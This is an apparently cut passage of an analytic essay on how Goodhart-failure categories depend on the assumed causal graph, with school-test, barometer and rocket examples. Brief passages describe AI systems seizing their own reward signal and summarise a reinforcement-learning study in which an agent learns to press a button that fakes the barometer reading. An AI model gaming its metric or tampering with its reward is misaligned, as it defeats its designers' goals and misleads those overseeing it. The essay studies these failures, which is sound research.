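# How the Classification of Goodhart Failures Depends on the Assumed Causal Model

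## Proxies, causal graphs and the four Goodhart categories

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once somebody optimizes the measure. The economist Charles Goodhart made the observation about monetary policy in 1975, and people have since applied it to school tests, company targets and the training of AI systems. In a 2017 forum post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant sorted these failures into four categories: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. Each category describes a different way a measure can stop tracking a goal, and Garrabrant suggested different remedies for each.

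A single failure can fit several of the four categories. Suppose a school wants its pupils to read well and measures reading with a standard test. It tries twenty teaching programmes, one to a class, and keeps the programme whose class scored highest. A year later, the pupils on it read hardly better than anyone else. One analyst calls the failure regressional because the top class out of twenty probably had good luck on the test as well as a good programme. Another calls it causal because the programme drilled test technique, which raises scores without improving reading. A third calls it extremal because the winning scores were near the top of the scale, where the last few marks depend on trick questions and scores no longer track reading ability as they do in the middle.

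The analysts disagree partly about checkable facts, such as whether the programme drilled test technique, and partly about how to draw the causal graph. If the first analyst's graph has no variable for test technique, the effect of technique on the scores becomes unexplained variation, which is what "luck" meant. This raises the question of how far a label such as "regressional" describes the failure and how far it describes the analyst's assumed causal model. If it mostly describes the model, anyone choosing a remedy also needs to know what the label is useful for.

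*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) meets the same difficulty with AI systems that seize control of their own reward signal instead of doing what earns the reward. It suggests that this failure could be classed as extremal, because options that score extremely well on a proxy tend to be abnormal, or as causal, because the system's intervention breaks the correlation between the signal and the behaviour people wanted. It leaves open whether the failure belongs to any of the four categories.

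### Goals, proxies and graphs

In the school example, the goal, G, is reading skill, which the school (the optimizer) wants to increase. The proxy, M, is the test score, which the school optimizes instead. Noise is anything that affects the score or the skill but has no variable of its own, such as a bad night's sleep, a lucky guess, or a passage about horses for a child who loves horses.

A causal graph joins variables by arrows that run from cause to effect, and a rule for each variable says how it depends on its causes. For the school the simplest graph has one arrow, from skill to score, and the rule is

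score = skill + noise.

Like any causal graph, this one leaves out most relevant factors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, modeled with a flame that depends on the gas level and the igniter. The flame also needs oxygen, but the model has no variable for it, so the equations hold only while there is enough oxygen. Whether a cause counts as direct also depends on the choice of variables. Skill may be a direct cause of the score in a graph with only those two variables, but an indirect cause in a graph that adds a third variable between them, such as the number of questions the pupil has time to finish.

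An optimizer can use a proxy through selection or intervention. Selection means choosing among existing cases by their proxy value without changing them, as when the school picks the highest-scoring pupils for a reading prize. Intervention means setting a variable from outside. For example, the head teacher would intervene on the score by typing a higher one into the records.

The notation for an intervention is do(M = m), and Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, define it as an operation on the equations. Strike out the equation for M, write M = m in its place, and leave every other equation alone. In the graph, this deletes the arrows into M and keeps the arrows out of it. For the school the change looks like this:

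- before: skill → score ← noise
- after do(score = m): skill, noise and score = m, with no arrows between them

A high score gives a teacher reason to expect a good reader, unless the teacher knows that the head teacher typed it in. Galles and Pearl make the point with a lawn sprinkler that runs mostly in dry seasons. Someone who sees it running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who has just switched it on can infer neither.

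The size of this difference depends on the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines Cheryl, who on a fifth of days has a potassium deficiency that she cannot notice. The deficiency makes her likely both to eat a banana and to get a migraine, but bananas have no effect on migraines. Her chance of a migraine is about 65% on days when she eats a banana and about 12% on other days. Under both do(banana) and do(no banana), the chance is 26%, which is her overall rate. Changing how often she eats bananas would therefore not change how often she gets migraines, despite the strong correlation.

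Most interventions on a proxy influence its value without setting it directly. Drilling a class in test technique, for example, raises its reading scores, but better readers still outscore worse ones, so the causal arrow from reading skill to score remains. An intervention that changes a variable but leaves the arrows into it intact is called a soft intervention.

### Goodhart's sentence and Garrabrant's categories

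Goodhart's original remark, made at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." Central banks had begun to use monetary targets. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had so far shown the most stable relation to nominal incomes, and hence to inflation, and hoped to control inflation by controlling that measure. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. According to the first-person account in *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

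Goodhart meant his law as a joke with some limited evidence behind it, and in Radix UK's *Big data* he spoke of being better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for hundreds of serious articles. His original sentence doesn't specify a mechanism, but the later account describes two. The people under control change their behaviour to meet the target, and the authorities, who want to claim success, change their own behaviour or ignore others' manipulation of the figures. In his post, Garrabrant starts from Goodhart's sentence and argues that it covers at least four mechanisms.

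In a regressional failure, selecting for the proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Garrabrant's running example is basketball. Height is correlated with ability and directly contributes to it, yet the best player at the time was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good. The relation between height and ability still holds, but ability also depends on other traits, and the tallest candidates are not especially likely to be outstanding in those.

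A causal failure occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated, but not because the proxy affects the goal. Either the goal causes the proxy or a third variable causes both, so raising the proxy without acting on that cause leaves the goal unchanged. Garrabrant gives the example of a person who wants to be taller, notices that basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain.

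The basketball example now makes ability the proxy and height the goal, reversing their earlier roles. Without the swap, the example would not show a causal failure, because height does help a player. Someone who could add two inches to a player's legs would expect some improvement.

Extremal failures occur because cases with an extreme proxy value may differ greatly from the ordinary cases in which people observed the correlation. For example, height correlates with basketball ability, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, would have struggled to play. Garrabrant adds that extreme cases can be so rare that a complete mismatch among them barely affects the overall correlation, so good data from the ordinary range offer little warning. The post also gives the example of a taste for sugar, which served people well where sugar was scarce and correlated with nutrition, but serves them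 badly where they can have as much as they like.

The adversarial category requires other agents with their own goals. When an optimizer relies on a proxy, these agents gain a reason to make high proxy values coincide with what they want, and this destroys the proxy's link with what the optimizer wants. For example, aspiring professional basketball players might lie about their height. Garrabrant regards this as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, a view that fits Goodhart's own remarks about people who adjust their behaviour to meet a target.

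Garrabrant also offers two ways to tell categories apart. A causal failure disappears if the optimizer samples a case with a high proxy value instead of causing one. An extremal failure, unlike a regressional one, disappears if the proxy and goal follow a joint normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. Both tests are sound, but the first requires an analyst to know already what counts as sampling, and the second requires knowing what the distribution looks like in a region where there may be almost no data.

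### What the 2018 paper added

Garrabrant's post is informal. In *New paper* (2018), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Garrabrant credits David Manheim with helping to write up the taxonomy in more detail. The resulting paper, Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), uses a formal setting. A system has a set of possible states, and each state s has a goal value G(s) and a proxy value M(s), both real numbers. The optimizer, called the regulator, cannot act on G directly, so it picks a threshold c and permits only states with M(s) ≥ c. In the school example, this means keeping only the programmes whose classes averaged at least 85.

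The threshold alone is enough to produce regressional and extremal failures. A causal failure requires the regulator to intervene, and an adversarial failure requires a second actor.

Within three of the categories the paper distinguishes subcategories. Extremal failures divide according to whether the fault lies in what the regulator learned or in the system. Under "model insufficiency" one relation holds everywhere, but the regulator has learned a simplified version of it that is accurate only near the data, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve that is nearly straight over the observed stretch. Under "change in regime" the relation itself changes past some point a:

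G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a.

One example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, so that a given reading corresponds to more damage than it does in weaker winds.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish causal failures by where in the graph the regulator intervenes. The regulator may intervene on the proxy itself, as when a teacher changes the grades, on an intermediary between goal and proxy, or on a shared cause. For example, if scores on two tests correlate partly because some students are better at taking tests, a teacher who trains everyone in test-taking will probably weaken the correlation.

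That last case makes the category wider than it was in Garrabrant's 2017 post, where a causal failure meant that someone intervened on the proxy and the goal did not improve. An intervention on a shared cause may improve the goal and do no damage except to make the proxy less informative. Two people who agree on the graph and the facts could therefore still disagree about the label, because one uses the post's definition and the other uses the paper's.

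Adversarial failures fall into two types, depending on whether the regulator created the incentive. An agent may know which metric the regulator will use and exploit it without being offered a reward. The paper connects this pattern with Campbell's law, a similar maxim about social indicators. Alternatively, the regulator may reward agents for the proxy. For example, the British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras in response.

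Manheim and Garrabrant consider cases in which the regulator has the wrong causal graph and has overlooked a shared cause, an intermediary or an additional cause. They hold that if such a regulator only selects, the mistake can produce a regressional or an extremal failure but never a causal one. A mistake about causes is therefore not enough to classify a failure as causal.

### The regressional formula

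Only the regressional category has a simple exact formula. Let the proxy be M = G + noise, where the goal G and the noise are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. We want to find E[G | M = m], the average goal value among cases whose proxy value is m.

When everything is normal, this average is a straight-line function of m, and because the means are zero the line passes through the origin. Its slope is the covariance of G and M (how far they vary together) divided by the variance of M (how widely M spreads). The noise is independent of G, so the only thing G shares with M is G itself, and the covariance equals Var(G). The variance of M is the sum of the two variances. Hence

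E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)).

If skill and luck have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so the best estimate of skill for a pupil who scores 4 points above average is 2 points above average. This also follows from symmetry, because skill and luck have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of the 4 points. If luck has three times the variance of skill, the estimate drops to 1 point, and if it has a third of the variance, the estimate rises to 3. The formula also applies to a threshold rule, because the average skill of everyone above the threshold is the same fraction of their average score.

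All this concerns selection. If the head instead typed the 4 into the records, the graph with an arrow from skill to score would give E[G | do(M = 4)] = 0, the average across all pupils.

Psychologists who work on testing call the same formula Kelley's method. *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* gives the predicted true score as reliability × the person's score + (1 − reliability) × the group mean, where the test's reliability is again Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)). Psychologists make this correction because observed scores correlate with their own errors. *Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing* notes that people with above-average scores are therefore more likely to have had errors in their favour.

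Kelley's version also shows that two people with the same score on the same test can get different estimates if the analyst compares them with different groups. Assuming zero means hides this. With a reliability of one half, a score of 70 gives an estimate of 65 in a group that averages 60, and 60 in a group that averages 50. The choice of comparison group therefore affects how large the shortfall looks.

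This result also depends on the noise being normally distributed. Demski and Garrabrant give a case where G is normal with variance 1 and the noise is either +10 or −10 with even odds. A proxy value of 11 then almost certainly means a goal of 1 and noise of +10, whereas the straight-line formula would predict a goal of about 0.11. A proxy of 9 points to a goal of −1, and a proxy of −9 to a goal of +1, so choosing the higher proxy value means choosing the worse case. With normal noise, the estimated goal always rises with the proxy, so the option with the highest score is still the best bet, even though its goal value tends to fall short of that score.

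For that reason some readers doubt that the regressional category belongs under Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, argues that in such a case the measure was imperfect before anyone optimized it and is no worse at the top of the range. The formula supports this, since the slope is the same at 4 as at 40. Reading the score as if it were the skill is a common and serious mistake, and it seems reasonable to keep a category for it, but it does not involve the collapse of a regularity, which is what Goodhart described in 1975.

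### What an analyst has to supply

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that causal inference is about the consequences of interventions and needs assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistics. The school's scores, even paired with a perfect measure of reading skill, are not enough to determine which of the four Goodhart categories applies. The analyst has to add five things.

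- The variables. If test technique has a variable of its own, its effect on scores is a cause that somebody can trace; if it has none, it is part of the noise. Another agent's goal, such as a publisher's wish to sell the programme, also has to be in the model before anyone can call the failure adversarial.
- The arrows. A correlation between skill and score is compatible with an arrow in either direction or with a shared cause. When the equations are linear and the noise is normal, which is exactly the setting of the regressional formula, even unlimited data on the two variables cannot show which way the arrow runs.
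- The shape of the noise. Its variance fixes the size of the expected shortfall, and its distribution decides whether a straight line is the right prediction at all.
- The ordinary range, meaning the proxy values at which somebody actually observed the link with the goal. If earlier classes averaged between 40 and 70, a class that averages 95 lies outside it, and an extremal failure becomes a possibility.
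- Whether the optimizer selected or intervened. The school did both: it selected among twenty programmes, and each programme was an intervention on the pupils who sat through it.

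## Arrow direction and the line between regressional and causal failure

An analyst can change the label on a failure just by reversing an arrow in the causal graph. Suppose a primary school tests its pupils' reading in September and measures their reading skill thoroughly the following June. The September score is the proxy, M, and skill in June is the goal, G. The school expresses both in points above or below the average. M and G are jointly normal, and in the school's records Var(G) = 1, Var(M) = 2 and their covariance is 1. Three analysts explain these records with three different graphs.

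### Three graphs for the same records

- Graph A: the goal causes the proxy. This analyst thinks pupils' skill relative to their classmates hardly changes in a year, so the skill measured in June was already there in September and produced the score. M = G + e, with Var(e) = 1.
- Graph B: the proxy causes the goal. The school puts high scorers into reading groups that cover more material, and the group shapes how well a pupil reads by June. G = M/2 + e, with Var(e) = 1/2.
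- Graph C: a common cause. Reading at home, X, raises both the score and later skill, and the score itself does nothing. X has variance 1, M = 1.25X + e1 and G = 0.8X + e2, with noise variances of 0.4375 and 0.36.

In every graph the noise terms are independent of each other and of the causes in their equations.

All three graphs reproduce the records. In Graph A, the variance of the score is 1 + 1 = 2, and the covariance is Var(G) = 1. In Graph B, the variance of skill is 2/4 + 1/2 = 1, and the covariance is half of Var(M), also 1. In Graph C, the variances are 1.25² + 0.4375 = 2 and 0.8² + 0.36 = 1, and the covariance is 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Two variances and a covariance determine a joint normal distribution with zero means, so no statistic computed from the records can distinguish the three graphs.

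Suppose the school now selects the pupils who scored 4 and gives them a prize. Their average skill is 4 × Cov(G, M) / Var(M) = 4 × 1/2 = 2. This calculation uses only the records, so the average is 2 in all three graphs.

Suppose instead that the head teacher picks pupils at random and types a score of 4 into their records in September. In Graphs A and C, the typed score changes neither skill nor home reading, so these pupils' skill averages 0. In Graph B, it puts them into a better reading group, and their skill averages 2 in June.

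| | Graph A: goal causes proxy | Graph B: proxy causes goal | Graph C: common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average goal when selecting M = 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average goal under do(M = 4) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Label for the selection | regressional | regressional | regressional |
| Label for the intervention | causal | no causal failure | causal |

The prize is a regressional failure in every column, since the winners' skill falls short of their scores, though the label fits Graph B awkwardly. The typed scores are a causal failure in Graphs A and C but not in Graph B, because there half a point of skill goes with each point of score whether the school finds the score or creates it. A head who hoped for 4 points of skill would be disappointed, but the records gave no reason to expect more than 2.

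In September, three analysts with the same records of the same act would therefore disagree about whether a causal failure was coming. The June results would settle only whether Graph B was right, which it would be if the pupils averaged 2 but not if they averaged 0. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) defines causation by this kind of comparison: M causes G if the distribution of G differs between do(M = m) and do(M = m′) for some pair of values. Telling Graph A from Graph C would require an intervention on skill. If a tutor brought pupils to a skill of 1 before the test, their scores would average 1 in Graph A and 0 in Graph C.

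Real schools probably mix these structures, so causal failure is a matter of degree. Suppose each point of score adds 0.2 points of skill through the reading groups, and reading at home accounts for the rest of the covariance. Pupils selected for a score of 4 still have an average skill of 2, but typing in a 4 produces an average skill of only 0.8. The intervention raises skill by 40% of the amount the correlation suggested, and the definition of a causal failure sets no minimum size for the gap.

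### When the records can reveal the arrows

This example depends heavily on the assumption of normality. *Distinguishing Cause from Effect Based on Exogeneity* (2015) analyses a case in which the cause follows a mixture of two bell curves and the effect is a linear function of it plus normal noise. At the school, skill might form two overlapping clusters, children who could read before they started school and children who could not. If skill causes the score, a single line and a single noise variance are enough to predict all pupils' scores from their skill, but predicting skill from the score takes a separate line for each cluster. This asymmetry is visible in the records and favours Graph A over Graph B.

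It is less clear how well such methods work on real data. Mooij and colleagues tested several of them on 100 pairs of variables with a known direction, such as the altitude and average temperature of weather stations. One of the best performers got the direction right 63% of the time, give or take 10 points, compared with 50% for random guessing. Mooij and colleagues also assumed that the variables in each pair had no common cause, and they say they do not claim the methods can distinguish a direct arrow from a common cause. Graphs B and C differ in this respect, and the success of an intervention on the score depends on which graph is correct.

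*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* objects for a different reason to Garrabrant's advice that an optimizer should infer the causal structure statistically before it intervenes. Inferring causal structure is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This matters for a system with hundreds of variables. The school has only two, and more computing power would not help because its causal structure cannot be inferred from normal data.

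### Noise when the proxy causes the goal

A regressional failure is supposed to occur because selecting on the proxy also selects on noise, and this is what happens in Graph A. The prize winners scored 4 and have an average skill of 2, so on average the other 2 points are luck.

In Graph B, the noise is in the equation for skill and represents everything besides the September score that affects a pupil's reading in June, such as a good teacher or a long illness. Because it is independent of the score, it averages 0 among the prize winners, who as a group were neither lucky nor unlucky. Their skill averages 2 only because each point of score produces half a point of skill.

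In Graph C, pupils who scored 4 have an average home-reading value of 2.5, which contributes 1.25 × 2.5 = 3.125 points to the score. Luck contributes the remaining 0.875. The same home reading contributes 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 points to skill. So 0.875 of the 2-point shortfall is due to luck, and the other 1.125 points arise because home reading raises scores more than it raises skill. The prize winners have the same scores and skill in all three graphs, but the part of the shortfall due to luck is 2 points, 0 or 0.875, depending on the graph.

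Manheim and Garrabrant describe regressional failure in two ways, which classify Graph B differently. In the first, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise, which is false of Graph B. In the second, it selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. That difference averages 2 among the prize winners in every graph, so all three are regressional failures under the second description. The paper's usage favours the second. It discusses a case built like Graph B, in which height above the ground and some other factor both cause wind speed, and counts the other factor's effect as regressional when it behaves like ordinary error.

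The school could remove the disappointment by halving every score. With M′ = M/2, the equation in Graph B becomes G = M′ + e, and pupils with a rescaled score of 2 have an average skill of 2. The same correction works in Graphs A and C because the records are the same. This correction is Kelley's method with a group mean of zero.

However, halving the scores does not change their order. The top 1% of pupils by score have an average skill of 1.88, compared with 2.67 for the top 1% by skill. The school still misses most of its best readers, as it would under any rescaling that kept the scores in the same order. In Graph B, it misses them because some pupils with modest scores had excellent teachers.

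Which information would help the school find better readers depends on the graph. Suppose the school replaced the test with the average of many similar tests, so that luck on the day cancelled out. In Graph A, the correlation between the average score and skill would rise from 0.71 towards 1. In Graph C, it would rise only towards 0.8, because even perfect knowledge of a child's home reading leaves out the other influences on skill. In Graph B, repeated tests would add nothing, because the original score put the pupil into a reading group. The school would have to measure the other causes of skill, such as teaching. All three analysts can call the failure regressional and still recommend different remedies.

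A definition based on the difference between proxy and goal does not capture which way the arrow points. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy, and allow the discrepancy to be correlated with the goal. In the school's records, the discrepancy M − G has variance 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 and covariance 1 − 1 = 0 with the goal, whichever graph produced the records. So even in Graph B, the discrepancy looks just like the independent luck in Graph A.

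Their results for normal variables concern what happens as an optimizer selects harder. Let the goal have variance a, the discrepancy variance b, and the two a covariance c. For a goal that varies more than the discrepancy, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the average goal above a high threshold m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The school's two variances are equal, but the same formula still holds because score and skill have a straight-line relation, and it gives m/2. The goal therefore keeps rising with the threshold, while the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination "benign". Among pupils with scores above 4, the correlation is about 0.27, compared with 0.71 among all pupils.

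This fading matters for diagnosis because Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy. Selection alone lowers the correlation from 0.71 to 0.27 in all three graphs, so an analyst who saw that drop might wrongly suspect that someone had tampered with the scores. A better sign of tampering would be a change in the slope, the average gain in skill per point of score. The slope stays at one half under selection but falls to zero in Graphs A and C when the head types the scores in.

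### Where the intervention lands

The direction of the arrows also matters within the causal category. Manheim and Garrabrant call an intervention on the proxy itself metric manipulation, which they define as setting the metric without affecting other variables. They add that it does not matter how the goal was related to the rest of the graph. This definition excludes Graph B, where a typed score changes a pupil's reading group and, through it, the pupil's skill. Typing a 4 into the same box is therefore metric manipulation in Graphs A and C, but in Graph B it improves the pupil's reading.

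For an intervention on an intermediary, take Graph A and put a variable between skill and score, the number of questions a pupil finishes:

skill → questions finished → score

If the school gives everyone unlimited time, every pupil finishes. Scores rise, skill stays where it was, and the scores no longer distinguish good readers from poor ones. Graph B has an intermediary too, the reading group, but there the chain runs the other way:

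score → reading group → skill

If the school puts every pupil into the top group, skill rises and the September scores stay the same. The link between score and skill also disappears in this case, but the school has what it wanted. Manheim and Garrabrant describe their subtype as an intervention on the chain "connecting Goal to Metric". They say it may raise the metric without affecting the goal, which applies only to a chain that starts at the goal.

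Intervening on a shared cause can raise skill more than selection does. Suppose the school in Graph C runs a campaign that brings every child's home reading up to 3.2. The average score is then 1.25 × 3.2 = 4, and average skill is 0.8 × 3.2 = 2.56, compared with 2 for pupils selected for a score of 4. But home reading no longer varies, so the remaining differences in score are noise. If the school now awards its prize to the highest scorers, the winners will read no better than the rest. A campaign that only halved the variance of home reading would lower the correlation between score and skill from 0.71 to 0.55.

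The school has succeeded if it stops there. But if it keeps using the score to choose pupils or judge further campaigns, it relies on a link that it removed by succeeding. Manheim and Garrabrant warn that further selection or intervention can then be counterproductive.

They also hold that a causal failure requires no mistake. Their example is a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If the regulator builds many in one area, the windmills slow the wind, and a model that was accurate before becomes inaccurate there. By contrast, *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* treats all Goodhart failures as mistakes of inference and sorts them by which part of the causal diagram the agent got wrong. A head teacher who takes Graph A for Graph B is mistaken about structure. One who has the right arrows but thinks a point of score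 produces a full point of skill is mistaken about function, and one who underestimates the spread of the noise is mistaken about randomness.

The two views differ on a head teacher who enters high scores to impress an inspector, knowing that this won't improve anyone's reading. The head teacher makes no error of inference, so the typology has no obvious place for the case. Manheim and Garrabrant would still count it as a Goodhart failure, because the records are useless from then on. The typology suits someone who is about to act and wants to know what to check, but what the head teacher believed makes no difference to someone who inherits the records and has to decide whether to trust them.

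### Studies that stipulate the causal graph

In most reported failures, the true causal graph is unknown, but a researcher who builds an artificial world can specify it. In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton (2020) did this for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

The program controls a dog in Scotland that wants to go for a walk. Air pressure is either high or low, and it is the common cause of the reading on a barometer in the house and the weather in the next period, as in Graph C. The reading and the weather each match the pressure 90% of the time. The program can see the barometer but not the pressure. In each period the dog can wait, press a button that sets the barometer to "high", leave with a coat or leave without one. A walk in the sun without a coat earns 8 points, and a walk in the rain with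 a coat earns 4. A walk in the wrong clothing loses 8 points, and each wait or press loses 1.

Ashton trained each of two standard algorithms of the time, DQN and A2C, ten times with the pressure hidden and ten times with it visible. In the first experiment, the pressure in each period was independent of the pressure in the one before. With the pressure hidden, A2C learned in all ten runs to wait for a high reading and then leave without a coat, averaging 4.15 points. DQN learned in all ten runs to press the button whenever the reading was low and then leave without a coat, averaging 2.05. When DQN could see the pressure, it found the best policy every time and averaged 5.39.

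The stipulated probabilities explain why the two policies score differently. Sun follows an untouched high reading 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so leaving without a coat is then worth 5.12 points on average. After a press, sun and rain are equally likely, and leaving without a coat is worth 0. Half of all episodes begin with a high reading, so the button-pressing policy should average (5.12 − 1)/2 = 2.06. Waiting takes one period on average, which loses a point, so it should earn 5.12 − 1 = 4.12. Both predictions are within 0.03 of Ashton's measurements. Pressing is also worse than leaving at once and dressing according to the barometer, which should earn 3.48. If the barometer controlled the weather, as in Graph B, pressing the button would have been the best policy.

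In a second experiment, the pressure stayed the same from one period to the next 75% of the time, so the current weather also carried some information. With the pressure hidden, A2C again found the best policy in all ten runs and averaged 3.58 points. DQN pressed the button in some form in all ten runs and averaged 0.87.

Ashton hypothesizes that DQN learns from batches of stored experience that don't record whether the button had been pressed, so rewards that followed genuine high readings mix with those that followed a press. A2C learns only from experience gathered under its current policy. The rewards in this experiment depended on the actual weather, so the designer had not rewarded the wrong thing. The program lacked the information it needed to distinguish genuine readings from false ones, and Ashton grants that adding past actions to its input might solve the problem. The networks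 were tiny and the algorithms date from 2015 and 2016, so the result is best read as an example of how a causal failure can arise in training, with little bearing on how often current systems fail this way.

Ashton labels the failure causal, specifically metric manipulation. The label is correct by Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions even though the graph has a shared cause, because the button acts on the barometer and the dog cannot change the air pressure. But Ashton also applies their term "shared cause" to most known AI failures, meaning cases in which a system maximizes its metric and neglects its programmer's goal, which is not what the term means in the original paper. Not all of the disappointment in the experiment is causal. Even a dog that never touches the button gets rain after 18% of high readings, because both the barometer and the weather are noisy. An analyst could reasonably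 call that part regressional and reserve the causal label for the further drop in the frequency of sun from 82% to 50%.

Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi give a more general treatment in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, a poster at ICML's *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)* in July 2025. They conclude that a model that learns from causally structured data without taking the structure into account ends up with a proxy that diverges from the true goal. Their formalism separates three causal relationships: the classic case of a confounding factor, a new structure they call "mirror confounding", and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. Each contains a goal, a proxy, the covariates from which the model learns and, where applicable, hidden variables.

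Few optimizers set a proxy directly, so it is useful to add covariates to the three-graph example. A school is more likely to change something further back, such as the hours it spends on phonics, and expect the score to change as a result. Suppose skill causes the score, as in Graph A. If phonics lessons improve skill, they raise the score through skill, which is the goal, and an average gain of 4 points in score comes with a gain of 4 points in skill. If the lessons teach test technique, the score rises by the same 4 points and skill does not change. The arrow between skill and score points the same way in both cases, so an analyst who knows its direction still needs to know where the school's action enters the graph.

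The positive answer of Majka and colleagues also cannot extend to every causal structure. In Graph B, a school that pushes up September scores only because good readers tend to have high ones, without considering causes, gains half a point of skill for every point of score, as it would expect from its records.

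## Selecting, intervening and who counts as the optimizer

Garrabrant's test for a causal failure is whether the failure disappears when the optimizer samples a case with a high proxy value instead of producing one. At the school, giving a prize to pupils who scored 4 is sampling, and typing a 4 into the records is producing. Garrabrant's own example of sampling is a programmer who picks an algorithm from a list according to how well each one does on some test inputs. The choice doesn't change how any of the algorithms performs, so it cannot lead to a causal failure.

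But suppose an inspector later uses the school's records to fill an advanced class and takes every pupil with a recorded score of 4. Half of them earned it, and the head teacher picked the other half at random and typed the score in. If skill causes the score, as in the first of the three graphs above, the pupils who earned a 4 have an average skill of 2 and the others average 0, so the class averages 1. The failure is still there even though the inspector only sampled. The head intervened on the scores without improving anyone's reading, but for the inspector the typed scores are one more source of noise, so the shortfall is regressional.

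The head and the inspector draw the system's boundary in different places. The head stands outside the graph and sets a variable in it. In the inspector's graph, the head's typing is one of the causes of a recorded score. Judea Pearl, who developed the do-notation, discussed this choice in a public lecture, *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* (1996). Scientists usually study one piece of the universe and treat the rest as background, and interventions come from that background. A model of the whole universe has no background, so interventions disappear and "the manipulator and the manipulated lose their distinction." An analyst therefore has to choose a boundary before applying Garrabrant's test.

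### Selection and control

Abram Demski's distinction between selection and control might seem to supply that boundary. The forum entry *Selection vs Control* (abramdemski, 2021) presents it as an attempt to split the idea of an "optimization process" into several related concepts.

A selection process generates candidates, measures how good each one is and outputs the best. Many computer search methods work this way. Measuring one candidate doesn't change the quality of the others, and only the final output matters. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, gets a single run and cannot start over. It steers as it goes, and every turn limits where the missile can go next.

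Demski looked for a sharper way to distinguish selection from control and found a difficulty with each candidate. Selection processes usually get better feedback than control processes, but a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. In control, earlier choices usually change the later options. But a gambler choosing among slot machines with fixed odds faces a control problem even though earlier pulls don't affect later ones, because every pull wins or loses real money. Defining selection as optimization in which only the end result counts would exclude natural selection, since every generation has to survive.

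Demski came to suspect that selection and control are two ways of analysing a process rather than two kinds of process. A chess program selects when it searches through possible moves, and controls when it plays one against an opponent and cannot take it back. If Demski is right, an analyst cannot use the distinction to find where the system ends, because choosing which analysis to use already decides that.

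Manheim applied the distinction to rockets. Engineers compare designs using equations and simulations, which is selection. A guidance system later steers the finished rocket on its one flight, which is control. In between, engineers build rockets and test them, often to destruction. These tests work as selection only if each one leaves the world unchanged. But a long series of test launches leaves debris in orbit that later tests may hit, so engineers who meant only to sample possible designs have accidentally changed the conditions they are sampling under.

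An example with invented numbers shows how the label depends on the graph. Suppose the engineers test ten designs in random order. Each would succeed 90% of the time in a clean orbit, and each launch adds 2 percentage points to the collision risk of every later one. The first test succeeds 90% of the time and the tenth about 74% (0.9 × 0.82), with an average of about 82% across all ten. The real mission, the eleventh launch, succeeds only 72% of the time.

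An engineer whose graph has no variable for debris will see that the mission did worse than the ten test samples suggested, and will probably blame luck. With debris in the graph, the test programme is an intervention on a cause of both test results and mission success, so the failure is causal. Garrabrant's test doesn't help here, because the engineers did pick a design by its test results. It is more useful to ask whether they could reset the system between tests. If they could clear the orbit each time, the tests would be pure sampling and the mission would succeed 90% of the time.

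Demski also doubted whether Goodhart's law applies to controllers at all, except perhaps for causal failures, though he soon retreated from this view. An observer can compare what a selection process measures with what its builders wanted, but a thermostat may contain no explicit goal. People see it hold a room at 20 degrees and infer that this is its purpose, so an analyst who reports a gap between its proxy and its goal is using a goal that the analyst supplied.

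### The empty inbox

In a forum discussion of the taxonomy, one commenter proposed separating regressional from extremal failures by when the proxy stops working. Under this proposal, a failure is regressional if the proxy stops working as soon as somebody optimizes it, and extremal if the proxy works until its values become very high. The commenter's regressional example was an empty email inbox, which is a decent sign that its owner has dealt with everything that needed doing, until the owner sets up a filter that deletes all incoming mail.

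By the definitions of Manheim and Garrabrant, this is metric manipulation, a causal failure, because the filter sets the number of messages to zero without getting any work done. Garrabrant's test gives the same result, since if the owner had instead picked out past days when the inbox happened to be empty, the work would probably have been done on most of them. The commenter's criterion is also wrong about regressional failures, because a merely noisy proxy keeps giving useful guidance however hard anyone selects on it. Immediate and complete failure is more typical of an intervention that bypasses the goal.

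Still, the commenter's label makes sense if each case is a plan rather than a day. Suppose 30 messages need action this morning, and the owner considers three plans.

| Plan | Messages left | Tasks done |
|---|---|---|
| Answer mail until lunch | 18 | 12 |
| Answer mail all day | 5 | 25 |
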